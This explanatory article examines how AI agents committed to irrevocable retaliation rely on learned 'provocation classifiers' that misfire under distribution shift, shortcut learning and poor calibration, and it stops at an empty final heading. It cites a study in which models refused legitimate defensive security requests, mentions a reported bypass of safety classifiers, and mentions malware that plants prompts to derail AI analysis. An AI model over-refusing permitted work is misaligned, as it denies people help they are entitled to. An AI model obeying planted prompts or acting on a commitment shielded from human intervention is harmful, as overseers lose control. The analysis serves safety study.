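# How distribution shift makes provocation classifiers misfire

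## What is a provocation classifier, and what is distribution shift?

A provocation classifier is a model trained to label another party's actions as hostile or harmless. An AI agent that has committed to retaliating against hostile acts needs something like this to decide when to retaliate. If the classifier labels a harmless action hostile and the agent retaliates, that retaliation is a misfire. Learned classifiers of all kinds are prone to error under distribution shift, which is a difference between a classifier's training data and the data it receives in use.

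Suppose two AI agents, A and B, run neighbouring computer networks. The networks exchange data all day and store each other's backups, so both gain from the link. A worries that B will one day use the link to break in, so it installs a detector that reads everything arriving from B's network and commits to cutting B off for good if the detector reports an attack. This commitment is irrevocable, because once the detector reports an attack, neither A nor its operators can cancel or interrupt the cut, which also destroys the keys that could restore the link.

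### Why an agent would bind itself

A can have reason to adopt this rule even though losing the link hurts A as well. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) discusses this kind of threat, which harms both sides if carried out. The threatener has no incentive to carry it out, before or after the event, but does have an incentive to bind itself in advance, because it never has to carry out a threat that works.

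Suppose the link is worth 10 to each network and a successful break-in moves 3 from A to B. If B breaks in and A does nothing, B ends with 13 and A with 7. If A then cuts the link, B ends with 3 and A with −3. After the break-in, A prefers 7 to −3 and leaves the link up. B can foresee this, so B breaks in. In game-theory terms, the Effective Altruism Foundation explains in its research agenda on conflict between advanced AI systems, the threat is not "subgame perfect" in a one-shot encounter, meaning that carrying it out is no longer the threatener's best move when the time comes.

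If A can no longer choose to do nothing, B gets 10 for behaving and 3 for breaking in, so B behaves. Retaliation doesn't have to be certain to deter B. If it follows a break-in with probability p, B expects 13 − 10p from breaking in, which is less than 10 when p exceeds 0.3. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Robert Aumann’s and Thomas Schelling’s Contributions to Game Theory* (2005) gives the general form of this result, along with Schelling's caution that investments in deterrence can become dangerous when there are false warnings.

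A's rule is what *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) calls a "hard" commitment device, which removes options altogether. A could have chosen a weaker "soft" device, which changes the incentives, for instance by adding a penalty for backing down. Schelling saw that such penalties are weak because, if A owed a third party money for backing down, B could pay the third party to waive the debt. A's rule leaves B nobody to bargain with and no human to appeal to. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025) observe in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene. Their historical example is Perimeter, the Soviet system for guaranteeing nuclear retaliation. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) used survey experiments to test whether automation makes a threat more believable.

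### Why the trigger is learned

A's operators could write the trigger by hand. Makers of security software have long done this with "signatures", patterns that match known threats. Scarfone and Mell's *Guide to Intrusion Detection and Prevention Systems (IDPS)*, a 2012 draft from the US standards agency NIST, gives the example of a signature that matches an email attachment named freepics.exe. An attacker who renames the file freepics2.exe gets past it. This weakness is worse for A than for an ordinary network, because a threat deters only if the other side knows of it, and a B that knows the list of forbidden acts can choose a harmful act that isn't on it.

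A learned detector generalises from examples. Its developers may train it on past actions that people have labelled hostile or harmless, or they may let it record a profile of normal activity for some days or weeks and then flag large deviations. For example, a profile might show email taking 13% of the bandwidth at the network's border during working hours, and the detector would raise an alarm when the share climbs well above that. Such a detector can catch attacks that nobody has seen before, but it can also flag harmless activity. NIST's guide describes a maintenance job that moves large files once a month. If the job did not run during the training period, it will probably raise an alarm when it does run. If that happened on B's network, A would sever the link over routine maintenance.

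Leskelä notes in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios* that simple automatic mechanisms make good commitment devices because outsiders can see how they work, but that they are too coarse and inflexible for complex situations. Even a simple mechanism needs workable trigger conditions, and choosing those takes a good understanding of the environment and of the other parties. A learned trigger can make finer distinctions than a hand-written rule, but the likely result, though this is an inference, is that B can no longer tell in advance what A's detector will count as an attack.

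"Provocation classifier" is a descriptive label, not an established term. The nearest existing use of the word is in *PACO* (2023), a dataset for training classifiers to spot sentences that incite readers against a religious group, which is a different task. None of the sources consulted documents a deployed agent whose trigger is both learned and irrevocable. Hammond and colleagues wrote in February 2025 that agents with commitment powers were "not yet widespread". Intrusion prevention systems are the closest products in use. They block suspicious traffic automatically, but their administrators can usually switch the blocking off. The direct evidence therefore concerns related detectors, mainly those for network attacks and malicious prompts, and any conclusion about an agent like A is an inference from that evidence.

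### Scores, thresholds and error rates

The classifier gives each action a score, say between 0 and 1, with higher scores for actions that look more hostile. A treats an action as a provocation if its score is above the trigger threshold. The classifier's error rate is how often scores fall on the wrong side of this threshold.

Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, of which about 20 belong to attacks. Let B's traffic have the same proportions, with each record standing for one action. Give A's detector the 70% detection rate that Axelsson thought realistic, and one false alarm per thousand harmless actions. A day's traffic then divides like this:

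| | Labelled hostile | Labelled harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In fact hostile | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| In fact harmless | 1,000 | 998,980 | 999,980 |
| Total | 1,014 | 998,986 | 1,000,000 |

The detection rate is the share of hostile actions that the classifier labels hostile, here 14 of 20. The false positive rate is the share of harmless actions that it labels hostile, here 1,000 of 999,980, or about 0.1%. The base rate is the share of all actions that are hostile, here 20 in a million, or 0.002%.

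Only 14 of the 1,014 alarms (1.4%) are real, even though the detector looks respectable on paper. With base rate b, detection rate d and false positive rate f, the share of true alarms is bd / (bd + (1 − b)f). When harmless actions outnumber hostile ones by 50,000 to one, the second term in the denominator is much larger than the first. Axelsson calculated that even a detector that caught every attack would need a false positive rate of about one in 100,000 for two thirds of its alarms to be real. He assumed his inputs rather than measuring them, but *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the problem persisted two decades later.

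Axelsson worried that a security officer would learn to ignore the alarms. A thousand false alarms a day is about one every minute and a half, and because A cannot learn to ignore them, the first one ends the link.

Raising the threshold would reduce the false alarms, but more attacks would be missed. NIST's guide says that reducing one kind of error usually increases the other, and that many organisations accept more false alarms to miss fewer attacks. That is sensible where staff can sort through the alarms afterwards, but A has committed itself to acting before anyone can.

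A score can also express confidence that an action is hostile. A classifier is well calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so nine in ten of the actions it scores at 0.9 are hostile. A would like to rely on calibration when choosing a threshold, for example by retaliating only at 99% confidence or more. But calibration holds only for a particular body of data, and the data can change.

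### Four kinds of shift

Here x is what the detector observes about an action, and y is the action's true label, hostile or harmless. The joint distribution p(x, y) equals p(x) times p(y|x), the probability of each label given the observation. *Self-Initiated Open World Learning for Autonomous AI Agents* (2021) uses this notation to define three kinds of shift and adds a fourth that the formulas don't cover.

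Suppose B replaces its routers, and its nightly backups now arrive as short encrypted bursts instead of one long stream. The bursts are still backups, but the detector's training data contained no bursts. Statisticians call this covariate shift, meaning that the distribution of inputs, p(x), has changed but the probability of each label given the input, p(y|x), has not. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) illustrates it with a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to do it with cartoons.

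In prior probability shift, often called label shift, the base rate p(y) changes while p(x|y) stays fixed, so hostile actions become more or less common, but hostile and harmless actions each look the same as before. This can make a well-calibrated classifier badly miscalibrated. Suppose A's developers trained the detector on a collection in which half the actions were attacks, and it was perfectly calibrated there. An action scoring 0.9 in that collection has a 90% chance of being hostile. On the live link, only 2 actions in 100,000 are hostile, so by Bayes' rule an action with the same score is hostile about once in 5,600 cases. A's threat can itself cause this shift if it deters B, because attacks become rarer and a larger share of alarms are false.

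Next, suppose that B's machines have always scanned A's for open ports now and then, and that A's developers labelled those scans hostile. A and B then agree to test each other's defences. The scans continue exactly as before, but they now help A and are no longer hostile. Here p(y|x) has changed while p(x) has not, which is called concept drift or concept shift. *Concept drift mitigation through community and spectral graph analysis* (2026) describes this as both harder to observe and more damaging than a change in frequencies alone, because the data can look the same while the classifier's decision boundary has become wrong. A can't detect the change by examining the traffic, because it results from the agreement, which isn't part of the detector's input.

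The last kind is behaviour that training never included. B hands its maintenance to a new AI agent, which begins to send A's machines automated proposals for fixing faults in the shared link. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) uses "semantic shift" for the appearance of classes absent from training. A's detector has only two labels, "hostile" and "harmless", so it will give the proposals one of them. Because those labels cover every possible action, one could instead call the proposals covariate shift, treating them as unfamiliar members of a familiar class. But bursts of backup data vary something that was in the training data, whereas the training data may hold no evidence about whether the proposals are hostile. An input is out of distribution when it comes from a source other than the one that produced the training data, as the proposals clearly do, and in distribution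 otherwise.

Papers use these names inconsistently, so it is safer to check what changed than to rely on the name. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) illustrates "label shift" with the arrival of a new class, which *Beyond Binary* calls semantic. Researchers on network attacks tend to use "concept drift" for nearly everything. For example, Zha, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Latent Manifold*, define it as any change in p(x, y), including covariate shift.

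### Where shifts come from

In practice the four kinds of shift occur together, and it helps to sort them by cause. New harmless behaviour, the most direct cause of misfires, usually involves covariate shift or a wholly new kind of action. *METANOIA* (2025), an intrusion detection system built for long deployments, addresses false alarms caused by new applications, rarely performed operations and changes in the environment where programs run. According to Zha and colleagues, even subtle changes in harmless traffic often produce a sharp rise in false positives.

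When an attacker invents a new method, the first effect is a missed attack, not a misfire. Misfires come later, because A's operators will want to widen the detector to catch the new method and its variants, and Axelsson warned that making any attack pattern more general increases the risk of false alarms. A new tactic can also change the meaning of an old act, as when intruders start using a remote-access tool that only administrators had used before.

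A changed environment can cause any of the four. *An incremental hybrid adaptive network-based IDS in Software Defined Networks* (2024) lists ordinary causes: someone updates or replaces a device, the number of users changes, or people change their habits. Zha and colleagues add that moving a detector from one network to another causes drift, so if A buys a detector that its vendor trained elsewhere, the shift is there on the first day.

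B is also a source of shift. Hammond and colleagues identify other agents' actions and adaptations as a key cause of distribution shift for any single learning system. Any data A's developers recorded before the commitment shows how B behaved when it was under no threat. Once B knows that it will permanently lose the link if it makes a wrong move, it may reroute traffic and replace some habits with more cautious ones. These changes are harmless, but none of them are in the training data.

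## Why does harmless but unfamiliar behaviour look hostile to a classifier?

Developers train a detector on examples labelled hostile or harmless, without giving it a definition of hostility. Training adjusts the detector's internal numbers until the hostile examples score high and the harmless ones score low, and it can use any difference between the two sets to do this. If the hostile examples happen to involve more traffic, heavy traffic will raise the score, even when a friendly neighbour has a good reason to send a lot of data.

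### One classifier, worked through

Logistic regression is simple enough to follow by hand, and researchers still use it: Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, and Shire and Kim (2026), in *PIDS-Bench*, both trained logistic classifiers to detect malicious prompts. Suppose A's detector measures two things about each action from B's network. The first, a, is the volume of traffic. The second, b, is how much the action involves services that B doesn't normally contact. Both are on a scale where a typical attack in the training data has the value 1. Training has produced this formula, with weights chosen here for illustration:

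s = −6 + 4a + 4b

The detector turns s into a probability that the action is hostile, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and A compares p with its trigger threshold. When s is 0, p is 50%.

| Action | In fact | a | b | s | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary traffic | Harmless | 0.2 | 0.1 | −4.8 | 0.8% |
| Known attack | Hostile | 1 | 1 | 2 | 88% |
| Data migration | Harmless | 1.5 | 1.2 | 4.8 | 99% |
| Slow theft | Hostile | 0.1 | 0.1 | −5.2 | 0.5% |

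The detector correctly classifies the ordinary traffic and the known attack, which resemble its training data. In the third row, B is moving its archives to a new storage provider, and for one weekend sends far more data than usual to servers that A has never seen. The migration exceeds the known attack on both measures, so the detector gives it a higher probability. With a threshold of 50%, A cuts the link. Raising the threshold to 99% makes things worse, because the migration, at 99.2%, still exceeds it and the known attack no longer does.

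In the last row, an intruder copies a few files a night through a service that B uses every day, and this theft scores lower than ordinary traffic.

At a threshold of 50%, the detector labels an action hostile whenever a + b exceeds 1.5, so it misfires on harmless new behaviour above that line and misses hostile new behaviour below it. Unfamiliarity alone does not raise the score, so a harmless new habit that involves little traffic and no new services would not be flagged. Detectors that work from a profile of normal activity do treat unfamiliarity as suspicious, so they are more likely to raise false alarms about harmless new behaviour.

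In *A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML*, Atif and Ali (2026) moved detectors between two networks. Detectors moved in one direction raised many false alarms, while those moved in the other missed almost every attack. Atif and Ali suggest, but did not test, that the detectors that missed attacks had trained mostly on floods of traffic and had learned something close to "attack means high volume". A detector using such a rule would miss quiet attacks, as A's detector misses the slow theft.

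### Where the weights come from

Training starts from initial weights and corrects them after each example or batch of examples. Let y be 1 for a hostile example and 0 for a harmless one. The standard correction subtracts an amount proportional to (p − y)a from the weight on a, and an amount proportional to (p − y)b from the weight on b, without using B's reasons for acting. If p is too low for a hostile example, p − y is negative, so both weights rise, in proportion to that example's a and b respectively.

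The training examples may also do little to determine the weights. In the table, volume and unfamiliar contact are both low for ordinary traffic and both high for the known attack. A detector with the formula s = −6 + 8a, which ignores b, gives those two actions 1.2% and 88%. One with s = −6 + 8b gives them 0.5% and 88%. All three detectors therefore behave almost identically on familiar data. But if B sends an unusually large backup to its usual servers, so that a is 1.5 and b is 0.1, the original detector gives it 60%, the volume-only detector 99.8% and the contact-only detector 0.5%. Whether A retaliates depends on weights that the training data barely constrained.

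### Shortcuts

A detector can also learn to rely on a cue unrelated to hostility. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, define a shortcut as a decision rule that performs well on test data from the same source as the training data but fails on data from elsewhere. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network could have used shape, the number of white pixels or position, and it used position. When the shapes appeared in other positions, its accuracy fell to chance.

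"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" describes a classifier that detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to recognise the hospital, for example from a metal token visible on the scan, and could then guess reasonably well from that hospital's pneumonia rate.

The usual way of testing a classifier cannot reveal that it relies on a misleading cue, because developers split their data at random and the cue appears in both the training and test sets. Adding more data of the same kind doesn't remove the cue. Geirhos and colleagues found systematic biases even in very large and varied collections.

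Detectors of network attacks have the same problem. *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (Yan, Lang and Li, 2026) examined two widely used datasets. In one, a simple search for three consecutive packets of lengths 60, 182 and 60 finds 88.57% of the traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), and 93.34% of its hits are correct. A single lost packet would break the pattern. In the other dataset, malicious connections typically last more than 500 seconds, and most harmless ones are far shorter. The recording software also labelled the harmless traffic "eth" and the malicious traffic "sll", but these labels depend on how the packets were captured. A detector that relied on them could treat all traffic as an attack at a site whose recordings are labelled "sll".

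One published detector, LUCID, uses several of these cues. Yan and colleagues tested it and measured a false positive rate of 0.53% and an F1 score of 94.89%. (F1 combines the detection rate with the share of alarms that are real.) When they altered or removed the cues, F1 fell below 50% and the false positive rate rose above 1%.

Removing one misleading feature may not be enough to make a detector work on a new network. Atif and Ali removed "time to live", a counter in each packet that depends on the sender's operating system and its distance from the receiver. In one of their datasets, the attacks and the harmless traffic came from different machines, so the counter identified the machine and thereby the label. Without it, the detector's F1 on a second network was only 0.05. F1 was 0.03 after they also removed four measures of packet length, and reached 0.81 only after they removed three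 more features. F1 on the original network stayed at about 0.997 throughout, so a test there would not have shown which version would work elsewhere.

### Why examples of provocation invite shortcuts

Serious provocations are rare. Axelsson's example had 20 attack records in a million, and A probably has even fewer to learn from, because it needs examples of B attacking. B may never have attacked anyone, and if A's threat works, it never will. A's developers would have to take hostile examples from other networks or stage them.

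*Network Intrusion Datasets* (Goldschmidt and Chudá, 2025) surveys 89 public datasets for building attack detectors and finds real malicious traffic in 19% of them, and in 13.7% of those published since 2020. Emulated attacks, which researchers launch on a controlled network to record them, appear in 85% of the 89. The researchers usually run the same tools that real attackers use, but the recordings also contain traces of the laboratory's machines, schedule and recording software, and a classifier can pick up any of these. The staged attacks can also be poor imitations. Goldschmidt and Chudá cite work showing that many recorded denial-of-service attacks, which are supposed to overwhelm their target, would not have done so.

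The harmless examples are often artificial too. Only 17% of the datasets have normal traffic that is entirely real. Some developers use traffic generators, whose monotonous output is easy to tell from an attack. Others record their own attacks and take the harmless traffic from an unrelated network, so every difference between the two networks also separates harmless traffic from attacks.

Fomin found the same arrangement in collections of malicious prompts. Of 17 datasets, six contained only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier can label every prompt in those eleven correctly just by recognising the dataset. A simple classifier identified a prompt's source correctly 96.6% of the time from the internal activity of a language model reading it. Of the 50 features with the most weight in the malicious-prompt detector, between 28% and 44%, depending on the language model,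 lost much of their value when one dataset was left out of training. This is good evidence that detectors learn shortcuts, but weaker evidence that particular shortcuts cause their failures on unfamiliar data. When Fomin disabled the 14 shortcut features found in one model, overall performance barely changed, because other features made up for them.

Developers also tend to collect harmless examples when nothing is wrong. *Mind the Gap* (2020) recounts an older argument by the security researchers Sommer and Paxson that "normal" network activity varies enormously and that machine learning is better at finding similarities than differences. A few calm weeks capture little of that variety. A's examples are likely to lack emergencies, such as B restoring its systems after a failure or moving data away from a flooded building. This activity is harmless, but it is sudden and heavy and involves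 unusual destinations, like many of the attacks in the training data. No source here measures this effect for a committed agent, but it follows from how the detector learns, and it suggests that misfires would be most likely when B is already in difficulty.

Training on calm periods can also make a detector miss attacks. Goldschmidt and Chudá point out that nobody can be certain real traffic is harmless, since it may include unnoticed attacks. If the slow theft was under way while A's developers were recording, the detector learned to treat it as normal.

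### Opponents who adapt to the detector

The shifts so far would occur even if B didn't know about A's detector. An opponent that does know about it will look for values of a and b that score low, whereas ordinary change may land anywhere on the plane. For example, by spreading the known attack over several nights, the attacker could reduce a and b to 0.6 each. The probability would then fall from 88% to 23%, and the attacker would still get the same files.

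Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) reports that Russian state hackers have modified their malware to interfere with AI-assisted analysis.

Atif and Ali simulated such evasion by gradually moving the measurements of attack traffic towards the average for harmless traffic. One detector's detection rate fell from 99.9% to as low as 45%, while that of a second, built on a language model, fell much less. Neither detector's false positive rate changed, as expected, because the harmless traffic in the test stayed the same.

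Widening the detector to catch attacks it missed leads to misfires. Suppose A's operators want to catch the slow theft and can only move the threshold. They would have to set it below 0.5%. Ordinary traffic scores 0.8%, so A would retaliate against the first normal action it classified. Retraining A with a better measurement, such as which files are leaving, would do less damage.

The AI company Anthropic described a trade-off of this kind in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). It uses classifiers to block dangerous cybersecurity requests to its model Claude Fable 5. After Amazon researchers reported a way to bypass them, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding. Anthropic accepts this because blocked requests go to another model.

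### Acts whose meaning changes

The same formula shows why concept drift, such as the change in the meaning of B's port scans, is hard to correct. Suppose A and B now also agree that each may inspect the other's systems for stolen data. B's inspectors connect to many services on A's network and copy a lot of material, so a and b are both 1 and the detector scores the inspection at 88%, the same as the known attack. Goldschmidt and Chudá list the reverse case, in which traffic that is harmless now may later be malicious, among the basic difficulties of their field.

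Retraining on the same two measurements has a limited effect. If three quarters of the actions with the same readings are now inspections and the rest are attacks, the best estimate the classifier can give for the probability of an attack is 25%. If the threshold for retaliation is above 25%, A ignores the attacks, and if it is below, A retaliates against inspections it agreed to.

A could add a third measurement, c, equal to 1 when an agreement covers the action and 0 otherwise. A weight of −6 on c would lower the inspection's score to 1.8%. But training adjusts that weight in proportion to (p − y)c, and c is 0 in every example from before the agreement, so the weight would never change. A's developers would have to set it by hand or stage some inspections to train on. Even then, an attack by B disguised as an inspection would also score 1.8%.

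### Would a more capable model understand intent?

One could object that these problems apply only to crude detectors. A modern language model can recognise a data migration. It could also read B's maintenance notices and apply the text of a new inspection agreement without having seen an inspection. This objection is strong against the worked example, where most of the errors come from using only two numbers. Better training also helps in practice. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, Anthropic reports that a classifier it retrained on revised data now stops far fewer harmless biology requests.

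How widely such repairs work depends on the examples. One of Shire and Kim's detectors had an F1 score above 0.98 on familiar data, yet it flagged about a third of the harmless, security-related prompts from outside sources. They then expanded the training data with harmless prompts that looked like attacks. This almost eliminated false alarms on similar specially prepared prompts, but most of those on the outside prompts remained, and adding more examples of the same kind didn't close the gap. They did not test whether examples from the outside sources would, and their detectors were small by current standards. Still, the result fits the logistic example, in which a correction depends on the measurements of the examples developers supply.

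An older study of larger language models, *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026), examined 2,390 legitimate requests that students had made while defending computer systems in a competition. The models refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", against 11.2% of comparable requests without them. They also refused more often when students said the work was authorised (21.8% against 11.6%). When Campbell and colleagues removed those statements from the same requests, refusals fell from 21.8% to 13.7%, so the difference did not arise only because students mentioned authorisation when asking for riskier things.

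These rates are historical, because the models date from 2024 and today's are far more capable. One of Campbell and colleagues' explanations depends less on the model. Attackers also claim to be authorised, so the claim is weak evidence of good intent, however well a model understands it.

Companies with much stronger models still run into this ambiguity. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a request to find vulnerabilities in "my code", which could come from someone repairing a program or someone planning to break into it. OpenAI responded by checking who is asking and whether they can be trusted, which the request alone doesn't show. Anthropic likewise reduces its safeguards for verified organisations, as *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* explains.

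A more capable classifier cannot detect intent that leaves no trace in the input. Suppose B copies A's stored backups to a second site. B may be protecting them against fire, or it may plan to read them next year, but in both cases the same data moves at the same hour with the same notice attached. Any detector must therefore give both cases the same score. If the input is equally likely under both intentions, then by Bayes' rule the probability that B is hostile stays at the base rate A already had. Checking identities would not help either, because A already knows that the sender is B.

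## Can the classifier's confidence be trusted in new conditions?

Errors on unfamiliar actions would matter less if the detector's confidence fell whenever it was likely to be wrong. A could then set a high trigger threshold and hold back in doubtful cases. But the archive migration in the logistic example already scored 99%, and a larger migration scores higher still. Suppose B moves twice as much data and relies twice as heavily on unfamiliar services, so that a is 3 and b is 2.4:

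s = −6 + (4 × 3) + (4 × 2.4) = 15.6

At this score, the detector assigns a probability of about one in six million to the migration being harmless. The doubled migration resembles the training data less than the original did, but the detector's confidence is higher. The score for ordinary traffic also rises as the traffic grows. At ten times its usual values (a = 2, b = 1), ordinary traffic scores 99.8%.

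### Overconfidence far from the training data

A's formula is linear, so s keeps growing. Neural networks draw much more complicated boundaries between classes, but *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that a large family of them behaves the same way. A ReLU network consists of units that each add up their weighted inputs and pass on the total if it is positive, or zero otherwise.

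Each unit is therefore either on or off for a given input. While the same units stay on, the network only multiplies by constants and adds, so each class's score is a linear formula like A's. Because the number of units is finite, so is the number of on-off patterns, and the possible inputs divide into finitely many regions with one set of formulas in each.

Multiplying all the measurements of an action x by an increasing number α moves it along a ray. The regions are convex, so a straight line that leaves one never re-enters it. There are finitely many regions, so the ray must eventually stay in one. In that region, the score for class k is α(v_k · x) + c_k, where v_k contains the region's weights for that class and c_k is a constant. The gap between the highest-scoring class and any other class therefore grows linearly with α.

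Networks usually turn class scores into confidence with the softmax function. The top class's confidence is 1 divided by (1 + the sum of e^(−gap) over the other classes), where each gap is the top score minus that class's score. As the gaps grow, the sum shrinks towards zero and the confidence approaches 1. With only two labels, softmax is the same as A's logistic formula, where s is the gap between the "hostile" and "harmless" scores.

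The proof excludes regions where two classes have identical weights, which Hein and colleagues can hardly imagine happening in a normally trained network. It also excludes rays along which two classes tie exactly, but a randomly chosen ray has zero probability of being one.

Adding a single ReLU unit to A's detector shows what changes and what doesn't. Suppose its developers have made it more tolerant of high volume:

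s = −6 + 4a + 4b − 6 × max(0, a − 1)

When a is below 1, the new unit is off and the scores don't change, so the known attack still scores 88%. When a is above 1, the formula simplifies to s = −2a + 4b. The migration now scores 86% instead of 99%, which is an improvement, but a migration twice as large scores 97%, and one ten times as large scores almost 100%. A large backup to B's usual servers, with a at 1.5 and b at 0.1, scores 7%, and one ten times as large scores almost 0%. The theorem predicts extreme confidence far from the training data, but the direction of the change determines whether the detector labels the activity hostile or harmless.

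### How far is far?

The theorem describes what happens as inputs grow without limit, but real measurements are bounded. A pixel can't be brighter than white, and the link between A and B has a limited capacity. For this reason, Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their result doesn't directly apply to images. To test how much scaling was needed for high confidence, they multiplied images of random noise by a growing factor until the network reached 99.9% confidence. The median factor was 1.5 for a network trained on handwritten digits, 28 for one trained on photographs of house numbers, and 8 and 10 for two others. Many of the scaled images were no longer valid pictures. But when Hein and colleagues cut the pixel values back to the permitted range, all four networks were still more than 95% confident about at least 98% of the images.

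Real but unfamiliar pictures had a milder effect. A network trained on ten kinds of animals and vehicles had an average confidence of 95% on familiar test images and 80% on pictures of house numbers, which fit none of its ten labels. A user who saw only the 80% would have had little reason to suspect that the network was labeling something it hadn't been trained to recognize.

The theorem doesn't cover every network design. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (Rashid, Hacker and colleagues, 2023) points out that layer normalisation, a step that rescales the values inside a network to a standard size, keeps the class scores bounded. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (2025) proves that in infinitely wide networks, one such layer is enough to bound the output, however far the input is from the training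 data. Language models normally contain layers of this kind, so the theorem's limit doesn't apply to them. But a bounded score can still be high enough to give 99.9% confidence, even if s can never exceed 7.

Developers can also reduce the overconfidence through training. Hein and colleagues trained networks to spread their confidence equally over all classes when shown noise, including noise altered to produce high confidence. For the network trained on animals and vehicles, average confidence on noise fell from 83% to 10%, the lowest possible with ten classes, and its error rate on familiar images did not rise. But its confidence on photographs of other everyday things stayed at 76%. Scaling the input could still push confidence to 99.9%, although the median factor required rose from 8 to 45. *Towards neural networks that provably know when they don't know* (Meinke and Hein, 2019) presents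 a method that guarantees low confidence far from the training data.

Rashid and colleagues add an extra class for unfamiliar inputs. Its score depends on the squares of the network's internal measurements, so for sufficiently distant inputs it exceeds any score that grows linearly. For A, this could mean adding a third label, "unfamiliar", with a score of 2(a² + b²) − 4, while "harmless" has a score of 0 and "hostile" keeps the original s. The doubled migration then scores 25.5 for "unfamiliar" and 15.6 for "hostile", so the detector labels it unfamiliar with almost complete confidence. The original migration scores 3.4 and 4.8, so the detector still labels it hostile, with 80% confidence. The guarantee covers only distant inputs, and most of the changes B is likely to make would produce nearer ones.

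### Measuring calibration

For less extreme changes, A needs to know whether 99% confidence still means being right 99 times in 100. The usual measure is expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort a classifier's predictions by confidence into bins, often 15, and find the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of predictions that were right. ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of predictions in each bin. It uses the classifier's confidence in the label it chose, so an action given a 0.8% probability of being hostile counts as a "harmless" prediction made with 99.2% confidence.

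Suppose a detector classifies 100 actions. It assigns 95% confidence to 80 of them and gets 76 right, which is 95%. It assigns 90% confidence to the other 20 and gets 12 right, which is 60%, a gap of 30 percentage points. The expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06.

Because ECE is an average over all predictions, it can look excellent for a detector whose alarms are nearly all false. Take Axelsson's imagined installation, with its million records and 1,014 alarms a day, and suppose the detector had these levels of confidence:

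| Label given | Records | Average confidence | Share right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile | 1,014 | 99% | 1.4% | 97.6 points |
| Harmless | 998,986 | 99.999% | 99.999% | about 0 |

The ECE is about 0.001, better than almost any figure in the studies below. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) also describes maximum calibration error, the largest gap in any bin, and recommends it for high-risk uses. The maximum error here would be 0.976. If a vendor gives A a low ECE as evidence of reliability, A should ask for the ECE on alarms alone.

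### Temperature scaling

Guo and colleagues found that the image and text classifiers of their time were typically overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) between 0.04 and 0.10. Larger networks tended to be worse. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still reduce its training penalty by becoming more confident about them.

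Guo and colleagues recommended temperature scaling, which divides every class score by one number, the temperature T. Developers choose T after training, using labelled examples they have set aside. For A's detector, the formula becomes p = 1/(1 + e^(−s/T)). A temperature of 2 lowers the probability for the known attack from 88% to 73% and for the migration from 99% to 92%. In one of Guo and colleagues' tests, temperature scaling reduced a network's ECE from 0.165 to 0.013.

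Temperature scaling works well when the new data resemble the examples used to choose T, an assumption Guo and colleagues state. It doesn't correct A's score for the doubled migration, which is still 99.96% at T = 2. As Hein and colleagues note, dividing by a constant doesn't stop s from growing. Temperature scaling also leaves the order of the scores unchanged, so the migration will look more hostile than the known attack at every temperature.

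With two labels, temperature scaling may make A's confidence estimates more accurate, but it changes A's decisions only as moving the threshold would. At T = 1, a 99% threshold means that A retaliates when s exceeds 4.6. At T = 2, the same threshold means that A retaliates when s exceeds 9.2, which A could also achieve by keeping T = 1 and raising the threshold.

### Why calibration doesn't carry over

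Calibration is an average over all the actions that share a score, so it can change when the mix of actions changes, even if each action keeps its score and its true label. Suppose that, of every 100 actions scoring 99%, 99 are floods of traffic meant to overwhelm A and one is a harmless bulk transfer. The detector is perfectly calibrated at that score. If B then stops sending floods, perhaps because A's threat has worked, but keeps making bulk transfers, every action that scores 99% will be harmless.

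Only the frequency of the floods and the transfers has changed, so this is covariate shift, and it also lowers the base rate. A's detector fails here even though the inputs are of familiar kinds.

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) made the first large comparison of calibration methods under shift. They distorted photographs in 16 ways at five levels of severity, gave text classifiers messages on new topics, and scrambled some of the inputs an advertising model used to predict clicks. Accuracy and calibration both worsened as the shift grew, with every method. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar data and after small shifts, but its ECE rose sharply after larger ones. On the advertising data, temperature scaling made the model's probabilities less accurate.

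The best method overall was an ensemble, in which developers train several networks separately and average their outputs. Ovadia and colleagues used ten networks and found that five gave most of the benefit. The three logistic detectors show why averaging can help. They gave B's unusually large backup 60%, 99.8% and 0.5%. Their average is 53%, which fairly reflects the uncertainty about that backup, while the average for the known attack is still 88%.

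An ensemble can't correct an error that its members share. The three detectors classify the migration as a provocation with 99.2%, 99.8% and 97.3% confidence. Their average, 98.8%, is just below a 99% threshold, so A would avoid a misfire. But all three are more than 99.999% confident when the migration is doubled, so A would misfire despite the averaging.

### Newer models

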